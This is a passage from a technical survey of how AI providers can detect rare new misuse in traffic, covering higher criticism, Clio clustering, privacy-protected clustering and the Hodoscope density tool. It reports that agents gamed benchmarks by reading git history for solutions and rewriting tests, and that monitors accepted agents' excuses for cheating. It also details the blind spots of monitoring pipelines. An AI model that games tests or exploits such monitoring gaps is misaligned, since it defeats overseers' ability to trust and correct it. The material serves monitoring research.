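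Arias-Castro and Wang obtained the same boundary for Poisson counts, as long as the expected count in each category is much larger than the logarithm of the number of categories. With 100,000 clusters, that logarithm is 11.5, so clusters of 10,000 requests easily meet this condition. When the counts are much smaller than the logarithm, the Bonferroni test is as good as any other for rare signals.

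These results assume that the provider knows each category's normal rate. Donoho and Kipnis (2020), in *Higher Criticism to Compare Two Large Frequency Tables*, instead compare two tables of counts, such as yesterday's and today's, without knowing the true rates for either. If a topic has not changed and the two days have equal traffic, each of its requests is equally likely to have arrived on either day. Its p-value therefore comes from the same coin-toss calculation used for the cluster with 34 of its 40 requests from this week. Donoho and Kipnis then combine the topics' p-values with higher criticism.

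The required r doubles when counts are high, because yesterday's counts are as noisy as today's. The rise in each cluster must be √2 times as large, so the boundary for 20 clusters rises from 235 to about 330 extra requests per cluster. A single cluster that grows from 10,000 to 11,000 is 6.9 standard deviations above expectation instead of 10, which is still enough to detect it. A much longer reference window would lower the boundary again, but only if each cluster's normal rate stayed constant.

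Evidence can also accumulate over several days. *Higher-criticism for sparse multi-stream change-point detection* (Gong, Kipnis and Xie, 2024) keeps a running test for each data stream and combines the p-values with higher criticism at every step. The paper simulated 10,000 streams, ten of which changed, and set each method to average about 5,000 steps between false alarms. Higher criticism took 12.4 steps on average to detect the change, and a test that used only the smallest p-value took 12.7. A test that added up the evidence from all the streams almost always failed to detect the change within 1,000 steps, for the same reason that RankShift's total misses a single cluster among 100,000.

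### Independence, known noise and fixed categories

Clusters in real traffic do not vary independently. A school holiday lowers the counts for hundreds of homework topics at once, and one customer's new product may raise several related clusters together. The number of clusters above three standard deviations then varies by much more than 11.6, and higher criticism gives false alarms. Donoho and Jin's 2015 review describes a version of the statistic that uses the correlations, but the provider has to know or accurately estimate them.

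The noise level is also hard to estimate accurately enough. If the true standard deviation of every cluster were 5% larger than the provider believes, about 214 clusters would appear to be more than three standard deviations above average, instead of 135. That excess of 79 is larger than the 65 in the earlier example and would set off an alarm on an ordinary day.

The Bonferroni test depends on the extreme end of the distribution, where there is the least data. If natural variation followed a t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which resembles a bell curve but has heavier tails, about 55 unchanged clusters a day would pass the threshold of 5.2 standard deviations, although the test is meant to give one false alarm in about 100 days. A provider can't avoid the problem by ranking each cluster's count against its own history, as RankShift does with whole windows, because reaching a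 p-value of one in ten million would require ten million harmless days, or about 27,000 years.

For gene data, Donoho and Jin rescale all the scores by their observed average and spread, following a suggestion by Efron. A provider could do the same across its clusters. This would correct the 5% error if it affected all clusters equally. It would not correct for heavy tails or for differences between steady and erratic topics.

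Finally, the categories have to mean the same thing in both windows. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found that programming's share of its participants' conversations was 52% lower with GPT-4o than with the older GPT-3.5, while role-play's share was 186% higher. Categories drawn up at the start of such a period would fit the later traffic badly. RankShift freezes its list of categories before monitoring begins and puts anything unfamiliar into a category called OTHER. Ahmed tested this on network traffic in which every labelled attack came from an address that was not on the list. RankShift's top five candidates included 23% of the true sources, compared with 64% when Ahmed simply ranked addresses by their current counts. Within OTHER, a rise in one address can also cancel a fall in another.

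A provider could instead cluster the requests from both windows together, without using their dates, so that a new topic could form its own cluster. With 100,000 clusters, one that had no requests yesterday would pass the Bonferroni threshold with only 24 today. But a news story or new game could easily produce that many requests on a subject nobody had asked about the day before.

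## Clio and the clustering of AI conversations

Clio forms categories from the conversations it analyses instead of using a fixed list. A language model then names each category, so an analyst can look through the names for anything unexpected.

### From conversations to named clusters

Clio starts with a sample of conversations. Claude 3 Haiku, a small and cheap model, reads each conversation and answers a fixed set of questions about it, such as what the user wanted and which language they used. Tamkin and colleagues call these answers facets. One facet summarizes the user's request in at most two sentences, and the model is instructed to leave out names and other personal details.

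Clio turns each summary into an embedding of 768 numbers and groups the embeddings with k-means. This algorithm starts with k centres and assigns every summary to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its summaries, and repeats the two steps until little changes. Each step reduces

Σ ‖xᵢ − c(xᵢ)‖²,

the sum of the squared distances between each summary xᵢ and its centre c(xᵢ). Because Clio embeds summaries instead of the original text, requests with the same purpose can end up together even if people worded them differently.

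A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, names each cluster. It reads 50 random summaries from the cluster and the 50 nearest summaries outside it, so that the name distinguishes the cluster from its neighbours. A run can produce thousands of clusters, which the model arranges in a hierarchy. It takes about 40 neighbouring clusters at a time, proposes broader headings for them, merges duplicate headings, and assigns each cluster to the heading that fits best. For example, "Assistance writing a dark comedy" might go under "Writing assistance".

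Analysts see the result as a tree or a map. They can colour the map by each cluster's size, growth or safety classifier score, and see how a cluster's contents have changed over time.

### Tests on known topics

To test the whole process, Tamkin and colleagues chose 20 broad topics, such as financial planning and theological questions. They had Claude invent narrower subjects within each topic and write 19,476 conversations about them in 15 languages. Clio summarised and clustered the conversations without the list of topics, then used the list to assign each cluster to one topic. This put 94% of the conversations under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing, and accuracy was above 92% in every language.

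Accuracy was 84% on a second set, which covered 18 harmful topics. The test data may explain some of the difference, because Claude wrote evasively about these topics and some of them overlapped.

People also checked individual stages on real conversations. They judged 96% of 200 summaries to be accurate and found that, on average, 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there. The inaccurate summaries mostly came from long conversations about several topics, some of which the model had left out.

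These are good results for a tool that describes how people use Claude, but they don't measure how well it finds rare uses. Each of the 20 topics had about 974 transcripts, or 5% of the data, which is 50,000 times the prevalence in the running example. If ten of the transcripts had come from a strange new use and Clio had put them all under the wrong heading, accuracy would have fallen by only 0.05 percentage points. Accuracy would not have fallen at all if Clio had buried them in a large cluster under the right heading.

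Researchers could measure power directly with an injection test. They would add 10, 50 or 200 conversations from one unusual use to ordinary traffic, and record how often an analyst who doesn't know about them notices their cluster. Tamkin and colleagues don't report such a test.

### What staff found

The evidence from real traffic is a set of cases in which Clio helped. In late September 2024 it exposed the network of accounts described earlier, which used Claude to produce search-engine keywords. Another large cluster contained sexually explicit role-play from many accounts that used the same complicated prompt structure. Clio also drew attention to heavy traffic from several accounts whose owners turned out to be reselling access to Claude. Some of this activity came in formats that a simple text search would have missed. Authorised staff investigated the accounts before removing them,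 because Anthropic does not ban anyone based on a cluster alone.

All three cases involved a lot of traffic. The paper doesn't report how large the clusters were or how long the activity had gone on, and nobody can count the campaigns that Clio missed. The cases therefore show that Clio can find large coordinated operations, but they don't establish the lowest prevalence it can detect.

Before the US elections of November 2024, staff had Claude 3 Haiku pick out conversations even loosely related to US politics or voting, and ran Clio only on those. Most of the resulting clusters the paper describes were innocent, such as explanations of the political system. Some led to further runs, a limited manual review and the removal of accounts, mostly for ordinary campaign work that Anthropic's rules prohibit. The run after the launch of computer use likewise covered only conversations in which Claude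 had operated a computer. Staff used the results to refine their safety measures and act against some accounts, but the paper does not name any particular risk they discovered this way.

### Concern scores and classifier flags

Clio can also help staff check their other detectors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave each of 500,000 randomly sampled conversations a concern score from 1 (completely benign) to 5 (needing immediate review). Tamkin and colleagues then compared each cluster's average score with the share of its conversations that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged, and found a correlation of 0.71.

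The disagreements were more useful than the correlation. The classifiers wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs, probably because CVs contain personal information, and discussions of the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They flagged 60% of conversations in a cluster of requests for an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content.

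A correlation of 0.71 means one measure accounts for about half of the variation in the other between clusters. It is weaker evidence of agreement on single conversations, because averaging over a cluster removes much of the disagreement. Both measures come from automated systems with similar criteria for harm, so they could agree closely yet miss the same new use. In a separate check on 200 conversations, the model's concern scores had a rank correlation of 0.84 with people's, but half of those conversations had already triggered a safety flag.

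Averaging the scores in a cluster can also hide a small group of high-scoring conversations. Suppose a cluster has 100 conversations, 90 of them ordinary ones with an average score of 1.2 and ten from a dangerous new use with a score of 5. The cluster's average is 1.58. For readability, the paper's chart of these results leaves out every cluster with an average below 1.75, so this one would not appear. An analyst looking for small groups would do better to sort clusters by the number of conversations that score 4 or 5.

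### How many conversations to sample

A group can form a cluster only if enough of its members are in the sample. If each request in the running example counts as a conversation, 1,000 of the day's billion conversations belong to the new use. The largest samples in the Clio paper had 1 million to 2.3 million conversations, and a sample of 1 million would contain only about one from the new use.

Tamkin and colleagues estimate that running Clio on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81 at 2024 prices, including $45 for the summaries. They assume conversations of 1,000 tokens and clusters of 100 conversations. The table applies the same assumptions to larger samples.

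| Conversations sampled | Expected number from the new use | Number of clusters | Largest share of one cluster the new use could fill | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | 10,000 | 1% | $488 |
| 10 million | 10 | 100,000 | 10% | $4,881 |
| 100 million | 100 | 1,000,000 | 100% | $48,810 |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 10,000,000 | 100% of ten clusters | $488,100 |

Suppose ten examples are enough for an analyst to recognise a new use. A sample of about ten million conversations would contain ten examples on average and cost about $4,900, but the chance of getting at least ten is 54%. For a 90% chance, the provider needs about 14.2 million conversations, at a cost of about $6,900.

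If a use appears in one of every million conversations, a sample of ten million will contain ten examples on average. A large provider could afford to cluster a sample of that size every day. Sampling one million conversations a day for ten days would cost less per day and give the same average, but the provider would have to cluster all ten days together. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that two runs on the same data produce different clusters, so an analyst can't simply match today's clusters with yesterday's.

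Conversations with coding agents are much longer than 1,000 tokens. If the average session had 100,000 tokens, summarising and clustering ten million sessions would cost about $250,000 at the 2024 prices. In a 2026 study, Anthropic applied this kind of analysis to about 400,000 sessions with its coding tool, Claude Code.

Filtering the traffic before clustering it finds more examples of the new use for the same money. Suppose a classifier that already runs on all traffic flags one in 1,000 ordinary conversations and half of the conversations from the new use. The flagged pool has about one million conversations, including 500 from the new use. Clustering the pool costs $488, the same as clustering a random sample of that size, but the pool contains 500 examples of the new use instead of one. If the pool is divided into 10,000 clusters, those examples could fill five of them.

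The election and computer-use runs relied on filters, which only help if they let the new use through. Restricting a run to a newly launched feature is fairly safe when the concern is that feature, but a safety classifier may not flag a danger it wasn't trained to recognise.

### Ten conversations among 100,000 clusters

Even if the sample contains ten examples of a new use, k-means may scatter them across clusters or put them in a larger one. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that it can group rare topics poorly. Splitting a broad topic often reduces the total squared distance more than giving a small group its own cluster, even if the reduction per conversation would be far larger in the small group. For example, reducing the squared distance by 0.3 for each of the ten conversations lowers the total by 3, while reducing it by 0.02 for each of 200 ordinary ones lowers the total by 4.

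A larger k leaves more cluster centres for small groups, but it also splits broad topics and gives analysts more clusters to read. Tamkin and colleagues keep their values of k secret because someone could use them to work out how much coordinated activity is too little to form a distinct cluster. An analyst can also skip clustering and compare how densely two sets of conversations fill each region of the embedding space.

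If all ten conversations land in the same cluster of 100, about five of the 50 summaries that the naming model reads would come from the new use. The model is instructed to choose a name that reflects most of the summaries, so the name might describe the surrounding topic and leave out the new use. But the model is also instructed to name harmful subjects plainly, and Anthropic has found that names tend to emphasise the most worrying conversations in a cluster. That would help with detecting a use that looks dangerous, but would also cause more false alarms. For example, according to the same guidance, correct legal information can end up labelled "uncredentialed legal advice".

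Information can also disappear before the clustering starts. Without proper nouns, the summaries of a harmless request and a dangerous one may be identical if the requests differ only in the name of an organisation or piece of software. A summary may also omit a single dangerous request made in the middle of a long, otherwise ordinary conversation. Each conversation goes into only one cluster, although Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that about 10% of conversations on its Claude.ai website covered several topics.

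Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse, because it looks for patterns across many conversations. They also warn that it can't prove that a pattern is absent. An analyst who finds nothing alarming among 10,000 clusters has learned very little about uses that occur in one in a million conversations.

### Minimum sizes that protect privacy

When Anthropic uses Clio for research, Clio drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts, because a cluster about one village or one small company could reveal who its members are. A model then removes any remaining cluster descriptions that contain private information. In a test on 5,000 conversations, an automated check found private information in about 10% of the originals, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final cluster descriptions.

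Suppose the minimum cluster size is 50 conversations. For a 90% chance of getting at least 50 from the new use, the provider would need to sample about 60 million conversations, which would cost about $29,000. All 50 would also have to land in one cluster. A minimum number of accounts can be even harder to meet. If the 1,000 daily requests come from 20 accounts, as in an earlier example, a cluster containing only those requests can't meet any minimum above 20 accounts, however many conversations the provider samples.

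When Anthropic's staff use Clio to look for misuse, they drop the minimum cluster sizes and the privacy check on cluster descriptions, so these safeguards don't hide small uses. Staff can also trace results back to individual accounts, but only a small number of authorised people can see these results. The remaining obstacles to detecting small new uses are the sample size, the behaviour of k-means and the analysts' limited time.

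In February 2025 Anthropic used the research version of Clio for its first Economic Index, a study of AI at work based on about a million conversations from seven days, according to Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025). In August 2026 Anthropic reported that it had renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and let three outside groups, from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR, design studies of about 250,000 conversations each. A sample of that size would have only a 22% chance of containing any conversations from the new use in the running example.

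The outside groups received only clusters and counts. Some clusters revealed violations of Anthropic's rules. The company routinely passes these violations on to its safety staff, so the research runs provide some extra monitoring. But Anthropic merges some clusters that are too small to release, and a merged cluster can combine unrelated activities. The company also plans to raise the minimum number of users substantially, because privacy testers linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Future research runs will therefore hide some groups that are large enough to appear now. Anthropic advises against using cluster sizes to measure how common a behaviour is, and recommends classifiers with fixed categories instead.

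### Clustering with a formal privacy guarantee

Clio's privacy protections depend on language models following instructions. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) found in *CLIOPATRA* that layered safeguards of this kind can still leak private information, which is a reason to want a formal privacy guarantee.

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, built a system at Google Research with such a guarantee, called differential privacy. Take two sets of conversations, x and x′, that differ by a single conversation. A process M is differentially private if, for every possible set of outputs E,

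P(M(x) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε · P(M(x′) ∈ E) + δ.

If ε and δ are small, the output is almost equally likely with or without any one person's conversation, so nobody can learn much about that conversation from the output. A smaller ε means stronger privacy.

Urania embeds summaries as Clio does, but finds the cluster centres with a version of k-means that adds random noise. It also adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips clusters whose noisy size is below a threshold. For each remaining cluster, a language model assigns sampled conversations keywords from a fixed list of about 200, and Urania counts the keywords, again with noise. Another model writes the cluster's description using only the most common keywords.

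The researchers measured what share of the topics found by a simplified, non-private copy of Clio also appeared in Urania's output. With no noise, coverage was 91%. It fell to 72% with ε for the clustering step set to 10, and to 8% with ε set to 2. Between those two ε settings, the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. The privacy guarantee is very weak even at ε = 10, since e^10 is about 22,000.

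Differential privacy doesn't rule out finding a group of 1,000 conversations, because it limits the influence of each conversation rather than of all 1,000 together. The losses come mostly from the noisy clustering, which produces fewer centres and puts many of them in poor positions. The noise in the counts matters less. At the setting Urania uses for cluster sizes, it has a standard deviation of about 1.4 conversations, which is small even for a cluster of 100. Small topics are presumably lost first, although the experiment doesn't identify which topics were lost.

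The keywords also make it harder to find something new. If the list has no word for a new use, Urania has to describe it with words for older ones. The researchers leave to future work the problem of updating the list as new topics emerge.

### Traffic the provider does not keep

A sample can't include conversations that the provider has already deleted. Many business customers, especially in regulated industries, want zero data retention, under which automated systems check each request and then discard it. Anthropic excluded these customers from Clio, even from its safety runs. If half of the new use comes from them, a sample must be twice as large to contain ten examples, and if all of it does, no sample will contain any. Even respectable customers' traffic can include misuse, because criminals can steal a company's login details.

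Anthropic explained in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (September 2026) that checking requests separately isn't enough, because the most sophisticated misuse can spread many tasks over several sessions and accounts. It had therefore started keeping data for 30 days with its model Claude Fable 5, but many customers found this hard to accept. OpenAI faced the same conflict. It had announced Private Safety Processing the month before, to monitor its frontier models without retaining prompts and outputs, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (2026).

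Anthropic's solution, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, entered public beta in November 2026. Customers store their conversations in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys, and nobody at Anthropic or the cloud company can read them. Automated systems look for patterns across a rolling window of that traffic. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that a suspicious pattern produces a "Safety Case", containing no prompts or responses, for the customer's security team.

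This restores the ability to connect requests over time, which helps detect attacks that an agent carries out in many small steps. It is less suited to finding a use that nobody has described. Anthropic lists signals of known dangers, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and signs of stolen credentials. Clio's discoveries depended on staff noticing an odd cluster and reading some of its conversations. Each customer's security team can do that only for its own traffic. If the 1,000 daily requests in the running example came from 500 companies, each team would see an average of two a day.

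A provider could in principle combine the companies' data without seeing any conversations. Software in each customer's storage could assign conversations to a shared set of cluster centres and report only the counts, after adding as much noise as Urania does. Over 500 companies, the noise in a cluster's total would have a standard deviation of about 30, so an increase of 1,000 would stand out clearly. The provider could then apply the tests for cluster counts described earlier. But customers would have to agree to share even the counts. The shared centres would also come from earlier traffic, so the software would count a completely new use under the nearest old topic.

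## Hodoscope and the comparison of densities between groups

K-means puts every conversation into some cluster, so a small new use can go unnoticed inside a larger topic. A provider can avoid clusters by giving each request an anomaly score based on where its embedding lies. The score can measure how far the request is from everything seen before or whether the region around it has become more crowded, and these two measures often give different results.

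### Distance from past requests

*Text-ADBench* (Xiao and Fan, 2025), a benchmark for finding unusual texts, includes several distance scores. The k-nearest-neighbour score is the distance from a text to its k-th closest neighbour. An isolation forest repeatedly splits the data at random and counts the splits needed to separate a text from the rest, with unusual texts needing fewer. The Mahalanobis distance used earlier on API traffic measures how far a text is from the centre of the data. Xiao and Fan found that simple methods such as k-nearest-neighbour did as well as deep learning on embeddings from large language models.

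A distance score can detect a new use from a single request, but only if that request lies in a sparse region. If the provider compares requests with one another instead of with past traffic, it can miss even a group that is far from all other requests, because the group's members are close neighbours of each other. *Hierarchical Reference Sets for Robust Unsupervised Detection of Scattered and Clustered Outliers* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a botnet, whose hijacked devices look normal because they all behave alike.

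### A tight group in a busy region

Suppose a flat map 10 units wide holds 10,000 requests from last month, spread evenly. The average distance from any point to the nearest request is then about 0.05 units. This week brings another 10,000 ordinary requests and 40 from a new use, all in a patch covering a thousandth of the map. Each of these 40 is also about 0.05 units from the nearest old request, so a distance score would not separate them from the ordinary requests.

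But the patch held 10 requests last month and holds 50 this week. By the coin-toss calculation used earlier, the probability that chance alone would put 50 or more of these 60 requests in this week is about 1 in 12 million for a given patch. The probability that this would happen in at least one of the map's 1,000 patches is about 1 in 12,000.

If there were only one new request rather than 40, the patch would hold 11 requests instead of 10, and comparing densities would not reveal it. But if that request fell five units outside the map, its distance score would be about 100 times the average.

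*Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies* (Grosso, Hindupur and colleagues, 2025) tested both approaches by adding small groups to artificial data. The table shows how often each method raised an alarm over 100 trials, at a false alarm rate of 5% per sample. The first two methods average a distance score over the sample. MMD and SPARKER compare the sample's distribution with that of the reference data. SPARKER, the researchers' own method, trains a few bell-shaped kernels so that they sit where the two densities differ.

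| Position of the injected group | Size relative to ordinary data | k-nearest-neighbour distance | Isolation forest | MMD | SPARKER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense region, one dimension | 4.5% | 9% | 9% | 100% | 92% |
| Far tail, one dimension | 0.25% | 82% | 18% | 7% | 86% |
| Dense region, two dimensions | 1% | 8% | 9% | 28% | 27% |
| Empty region, two dimensions | 0.1% | 76% | 11% | 18% | 50% |

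In dense regions, the distance methods' detection rate was little higher than their false alarm rate. In the far tail and the empty region, k-nearest-neighbour distance did much better than MMD, so a provider would want to run both kinds of test.

### How Hodoscope works

*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) applies density comparison to AI agents, which carry out long tasks by running commands and editing files. The tool helps people find misbehaviour that nobody has described yet.

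The researchers wanted people to make the final judgement because language models can miss a new trick. They showed Claude Opus 4.6 an agent using "git log", a command that lists a software project's past changes, to look up the correct solution to a coding test. The model called this a routine step and recognised the problem only after the researchers explained the trick. The post introducing the tool, *hodoscope visualization for efficient human supervision*, adds that monitoring models often accepted an agent's sophisticated excuses for cheating.

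Hodoscope first splits each agent's record into single actions. A language model summarises each action in two lines of about ten words, one for what the agent did and one for why. It leaves out file names and other project details, so the same behaviour in two projects gets nearly the same summary. Another model turns each summary into an embedding of 3,072 numbers, and an algorithm called t-SNE places all the embeddings on a two-dimensional map.

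The tool then estimates how densely each group of actions fills each part of the map. A group might be all the actions by one model. The estimate places a bell-shaped bump on every action and averages the bumps. Their width is

h = 1.06 × min(σₓ, σᵧ) × n^(−1/5),

where n is the number of actions in the group and σₓ and σᵧ are their standard deviations along the two axes. With K groups, the density difference for group g at point p is

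Δ_g(p) = f_g(p) − [1 / (K − 1)] Σ f_g′(p),

where f_g is the group's estimated density and the sum covers all the other groups. Reviewers see the map with the regions where the chosen group is denser in red, and can click on any point to read the action.

Hodoscope also produces a list of actions to review. The first is the one with the largest density difference. After that, the tool repeatedly picks the action i with the highest

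score(i) = w(Δ_g(xᵢ)) × min over j in S of ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖,

where S is the set of actions already picked and the distances are those on the map, scaled so that both axes have the same spread. The weight w rises from 0.1 to 1 as a positive density difference grows, and lies between 0 and 0.1 where the difference is negative. Multiplying by the distance to the nearest action already picked keeps the list from filling up with near-copies.

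### What reviewers found

Zhong and colleagues tried the tool on more than 63,000 actions in three testbeds. Each investigation took them less than ten minutes and required inspecting at most 12 actions.

In the first testbed, Commit0, an agent must rewrite code that has been removed from a software project. A comparison of 15 models revealed a cluster of "git log" and similar commands run by MiniMax-M2.5. The benchmark's creators had left the project's history in place, so agents could copy the original code from it. Nobody had reported this flaw before. Fixing it lowered MiniMax-M2.5's score from 50.0% to 18.8% and four other models' scores by about 12 points each.

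The tasks in the second, ImpossibleBench, have no honest solution, so an agent can pass only by cheating. Comparing GPT-5's actions on these tasks with its actions on the original, solvable versions revealed several kinds of cheating, such as rewriting the tests. Two of the three researchers had helped create ImpossibleBench, so they already knew what cheating on it looked like.

The third compared a coding model called iQuest with four others on SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs. Under blind conditions, the researchers rediscovered a known problem in which iQuest could read future fixes in a project's history. The "git log" actions that revealed this problem were 79 of iQuest's 4,006 actions, or 2.0%.

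### Review effort as a measure of success

Because Hodoscope doesn't classify actions, Zhong and colleagues measured how many actions a reviewer would read before reaching a confirmed case of misbehaviour. Fixed rules identified the clear cases, such as any edit to a test file. The table gives averages over ten runs, each using a random half of the data and a new map.

| | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | iQuest |
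|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in the group under review | 940 | 26,375 | 4,006 |
| Share confirmed as misbehaviour | 17.3% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| **Actions read up to the first confirmed case** | | | |
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Without comparing groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Without any density weighting | 11 | 149 | 40 |
| Without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| With older, weaker models for summaries and embeddings | 2 | 2 | 4 |
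| HDBSCAN | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random order | 6 | 91 | 29 |

Hodoscope reduced the amount of reading by a factor of 6 to 23 compared with random order. Removing the comparison between groups clearly hurt only on ImpossibleBench, where the result also varied widely between runs. On the other two testbeds, ranking actions by their own group's density worked about as well, presumably because the summaries of "git log" commands were so alike that they formed a dense spot. That ranking wouldn't work on general AI traffic, where the densest spots are popular topics. Without any density weighting, the list was spread out over the map and did worse than random order.

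The HDBSCAN algorithm forms clusters in dense regions and treats other points as noise. The researchers fitted it to the other groups' actions, then ranked the target group's actions by how poorly they matched those clusters. This ranking is close to a distance score and shares its weakness of placing one-off oddities alongside a concentrated new behaviour. This method did worse than Hodoscope on every testbed, even though the researchers used the known answers to choose HDBSCAN's minimum cluster size.

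The measure favours Hodoscope in two ways. It counts only actions from the group known to contain the problem, while a reviewer who didn't know which Commit0 model to suspect might have to check 15 lists. It also assumes that the reviewer recognises the first case on sight. On iQuest, the first 20 actions in the list included only 1.3 confirmed cases on average, and a lone "git log" command looks harmless. The map helps because it shows the whole cluster.

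Once people have recognised a behaviour, they can describe it to an automated monitor. Zhong and colleagues added six examples from ImpossibleBench to the instructions of four monitoring models. This helped the two weaker models, but the detection rate of the strongest, GPT-5.4-mini, fell from 86% of the cheating to 58% at a false alarm rate of 5% per agent record. The examples may have made it focus on those tricks.

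### Comparing this week with last month

To look for new uses, a provider could treat this week's requests and last month's as the two groups and subtract last month's density from this week's. By the mixture formula, a new use with prevalence ρ and density q changes the density at any point by ρ(q − p), where p is the density of the old traffic. This change is still proportional to ρ, but in a small region q can be thousands of times larger than p.

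Zhong and colleagues didn't test a comparison over time, which would probably be harder than comparing models. The problem was common in their data, where 17.3% of MiniMax-M2.5's actions on Commit0 exploited the project's history. A week of general traffic contains every use at once, so a new one could be a much smaller share. If an ordinary topic grew from 1.0% to 1.1% of that traffic, its density difference would be 1,000 times that of an equally compact new use at one in a million, and it would rank far higher. Dividing the densities instead of subtracting them would favour the new use, but also chance results in nearly empty parts of the map.

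The summaries would need different instructions too. Hodoscope's prompt tells the model not to repeat rare nouns, because they cause summaries to cluster by a project's vocabulary. Leaving these nouns out could remove the best evidence of a new use, as with Clio's summaries.

A provider could keep more of Hodoscope's advantage by comparing narrower groups, such as new accounts with established ones, or users of a new model with users of its predecessor. This would help if the new use were concentrated in one of the groups.

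### Distortion on the map

Hodoscope uses t-SNE to flatten the embeddings into a map because estimating densities in thousands of dimensions is impractical. *Local Two-Sample Testing over Graphs and Point-Clouds by Random-Walk Distributions* (2020) also describes this difficulty. t-SNE converts distances between embeddings into probabilities that two points are neighbours, then arranges the points on the map to match those probabilities as closely as it can.

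*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proved that a map of this kind doesn't reliably show how distinct the clusters are. Adding the same amount to every squared distance makes the clusters less distinct but leaves the map unchanged. Conversely, changing the squared distances between 200 equally spaced points by at most 1% produced completely different maps. Adding one point midway between two high-dimensional clusters destroyed the pattern.

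Bergam and colleagues also found that distant outliers often end up inside a cluster on the map, so a completely new use could appear in the middle of an old topic, where it is harder to see. The distortion did little harm on Hodoscope's testbeds. The position of the first confirmed case on ImpossibleBench and iQuest typically varied by only about one place from map to map, but those clusters contained dozens or hundreds of actions.

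Biologists use a method called Milo, which needs no map, to find types of cell that are more common in one condition than another. As *Dynamics of human cardiogenesis and its disruption in trisomy 21* explains, Milo links each cell to its nearest neighbours in the embedding space and defines many small, overlapping neighbourhoods. It then counts the cells from each sample in every neighbourhood and tests whether the counts differ between the conditions.

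### The missing false alarm rate

Zhong and colleagues describe the density difference as a visual guide, not a statistical test. It has no threshold, so it has no false alarm rate to report. Every map has a reddest spot, and Hodoscope rescales the weights, so the list for a week without a new use would look much like the list for a week with one. All three testbeds contained a problem, so the experiments don't show how long a reviewer should keep reading before concluding that there is nothing to find.

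Existing statistical methods can add a threshold. *Statistical Inference using the Morse-Smale Complex* (2015) suggests resampling the data many times to see how large a density difference arises by chance, or controlling the false discovery rate. Grosso and colleagues ran every method on 300 resampled datasets without anomalies and set the alarm threshold from the results. However, resampling individual requests captures only sampling error, not the natural variation in topics from week to week.

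Milo deals with this by using several samples from each condition, so that ordinary differences between samples count as noise. A provider could treat each day as a sample and compare the last seven days with the 28 before them. A topic that always varies by 10% would then need a much larger rise to trigger an alert. In *Benchmarking differential abundance methods for finding condition-specific prototypical cells*, Milo was among the methods that reliably found changed groups while controlling false discoveries.

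*Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* also applies this kind of testing to AI prompts, comparing batches of a model's internal activations with those from attack-free traffic. On a collection of jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards), the test detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests and indicated which features distinguished them.

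### From 2% to one in a million

The 2.0% cluster in the iQuest data was 20,000 times as prevalent as the new use in the running example (one in a million). Biologists have tested smaller groups. The *diffcyt* experiments added leukaemia cells to healthy bone marrow at 5%, 1% and 0.1%, but even 0.1% is 1,000 times the prevalence of the new use.

A rough calculation shows how Hodoscope's density estimate would cope. Suppose ordinary requests follow a bell curve in both directions on the map, each window has n requests, and the new use forms a tight group near the centre. The new use then raises the density there by about

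ρ√n / h

standard deviations of sampling error, where h is the width of the bumps as a fraction of the map's standard deviation. One bump covers about h²n ordinary requests. The table applies this to four cases, using the actual group sizes for iQuest. The last case is the pool from the Clio example, in which a classifier had already flagged half of the new use.

| Data | Size of the current window | Requests or actions of interest | Ordinary ones under the same bump | Rise (standard deviations) |
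|---|---|---|---|---|
| iQuest actions | 4,006 | 79 | 160 | 7 |
| Random sample of traffic | 10 million | 10 | 18,000 | 0.07 |
| All traffic for one day | 1 billion | 1,000 | 280,000 | 1.9 |
| Flagged pool | 1 million | 500 | 4,500 | 7.5 |

In a random sample of ten million, the new use can't be seen. In the full traffic, it raises the density at its spot on the map by 1.9 standard deviations, but about 100 other spots would rise as much by chance. A 1% change in the ordinary requests at that spot would also be nearly three times as large as the new use. A new use in an empty part of the map would be easier to see, if t-SNE placed it there.

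Summarising everything would also be expensive. Zhong and colleagues paid about $35 to summarise 11,855 actions, or roughly $3 million per billion actions. Most chat requests are shorter than these actions, and the cheaper models worked almost as well, so the cost could be much lower.

Human reading time is the tighter limit. A reviewer reading requests from the running example in random order would read about a million before finding one from the new use. If Hodoscope's 6- to 23-fold reduction carried over, the reviewer would still have to read at least 43,000. Finding the new use within four requests, as on the testbeds, would require a 250,000-fold reduction.

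The flagged pool is much more promising, because its rise is about as clear as the one in the iQuest data. But the 500 requests add only 11% to the ordinary requests at that spot. A topic that normally varies by 10% from day to day would often rise that much without any new use.

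## Monitoring by betting and the build-up of evidence over time

If the number of requests on a topic varies by 10% from day to day, that variation can hide a small new use on any single day. A provider that combines many days of data may still find it, because natural variation goes up and down while the new use adds requests every day. The provider doesn't know when the new use will begin, so it has to check the accumulated evidence again each day, and each check is another chance of a false alarm.

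### False alarms in a monitor that never stops

Suppose a daily test has a 5% false alarm rate. If nothing changes, the test has a 79% chance of raising at least one false alarm within 30 days and will almost certainly raise one within a year, and a lower daily rate would only delay the first false alarm.

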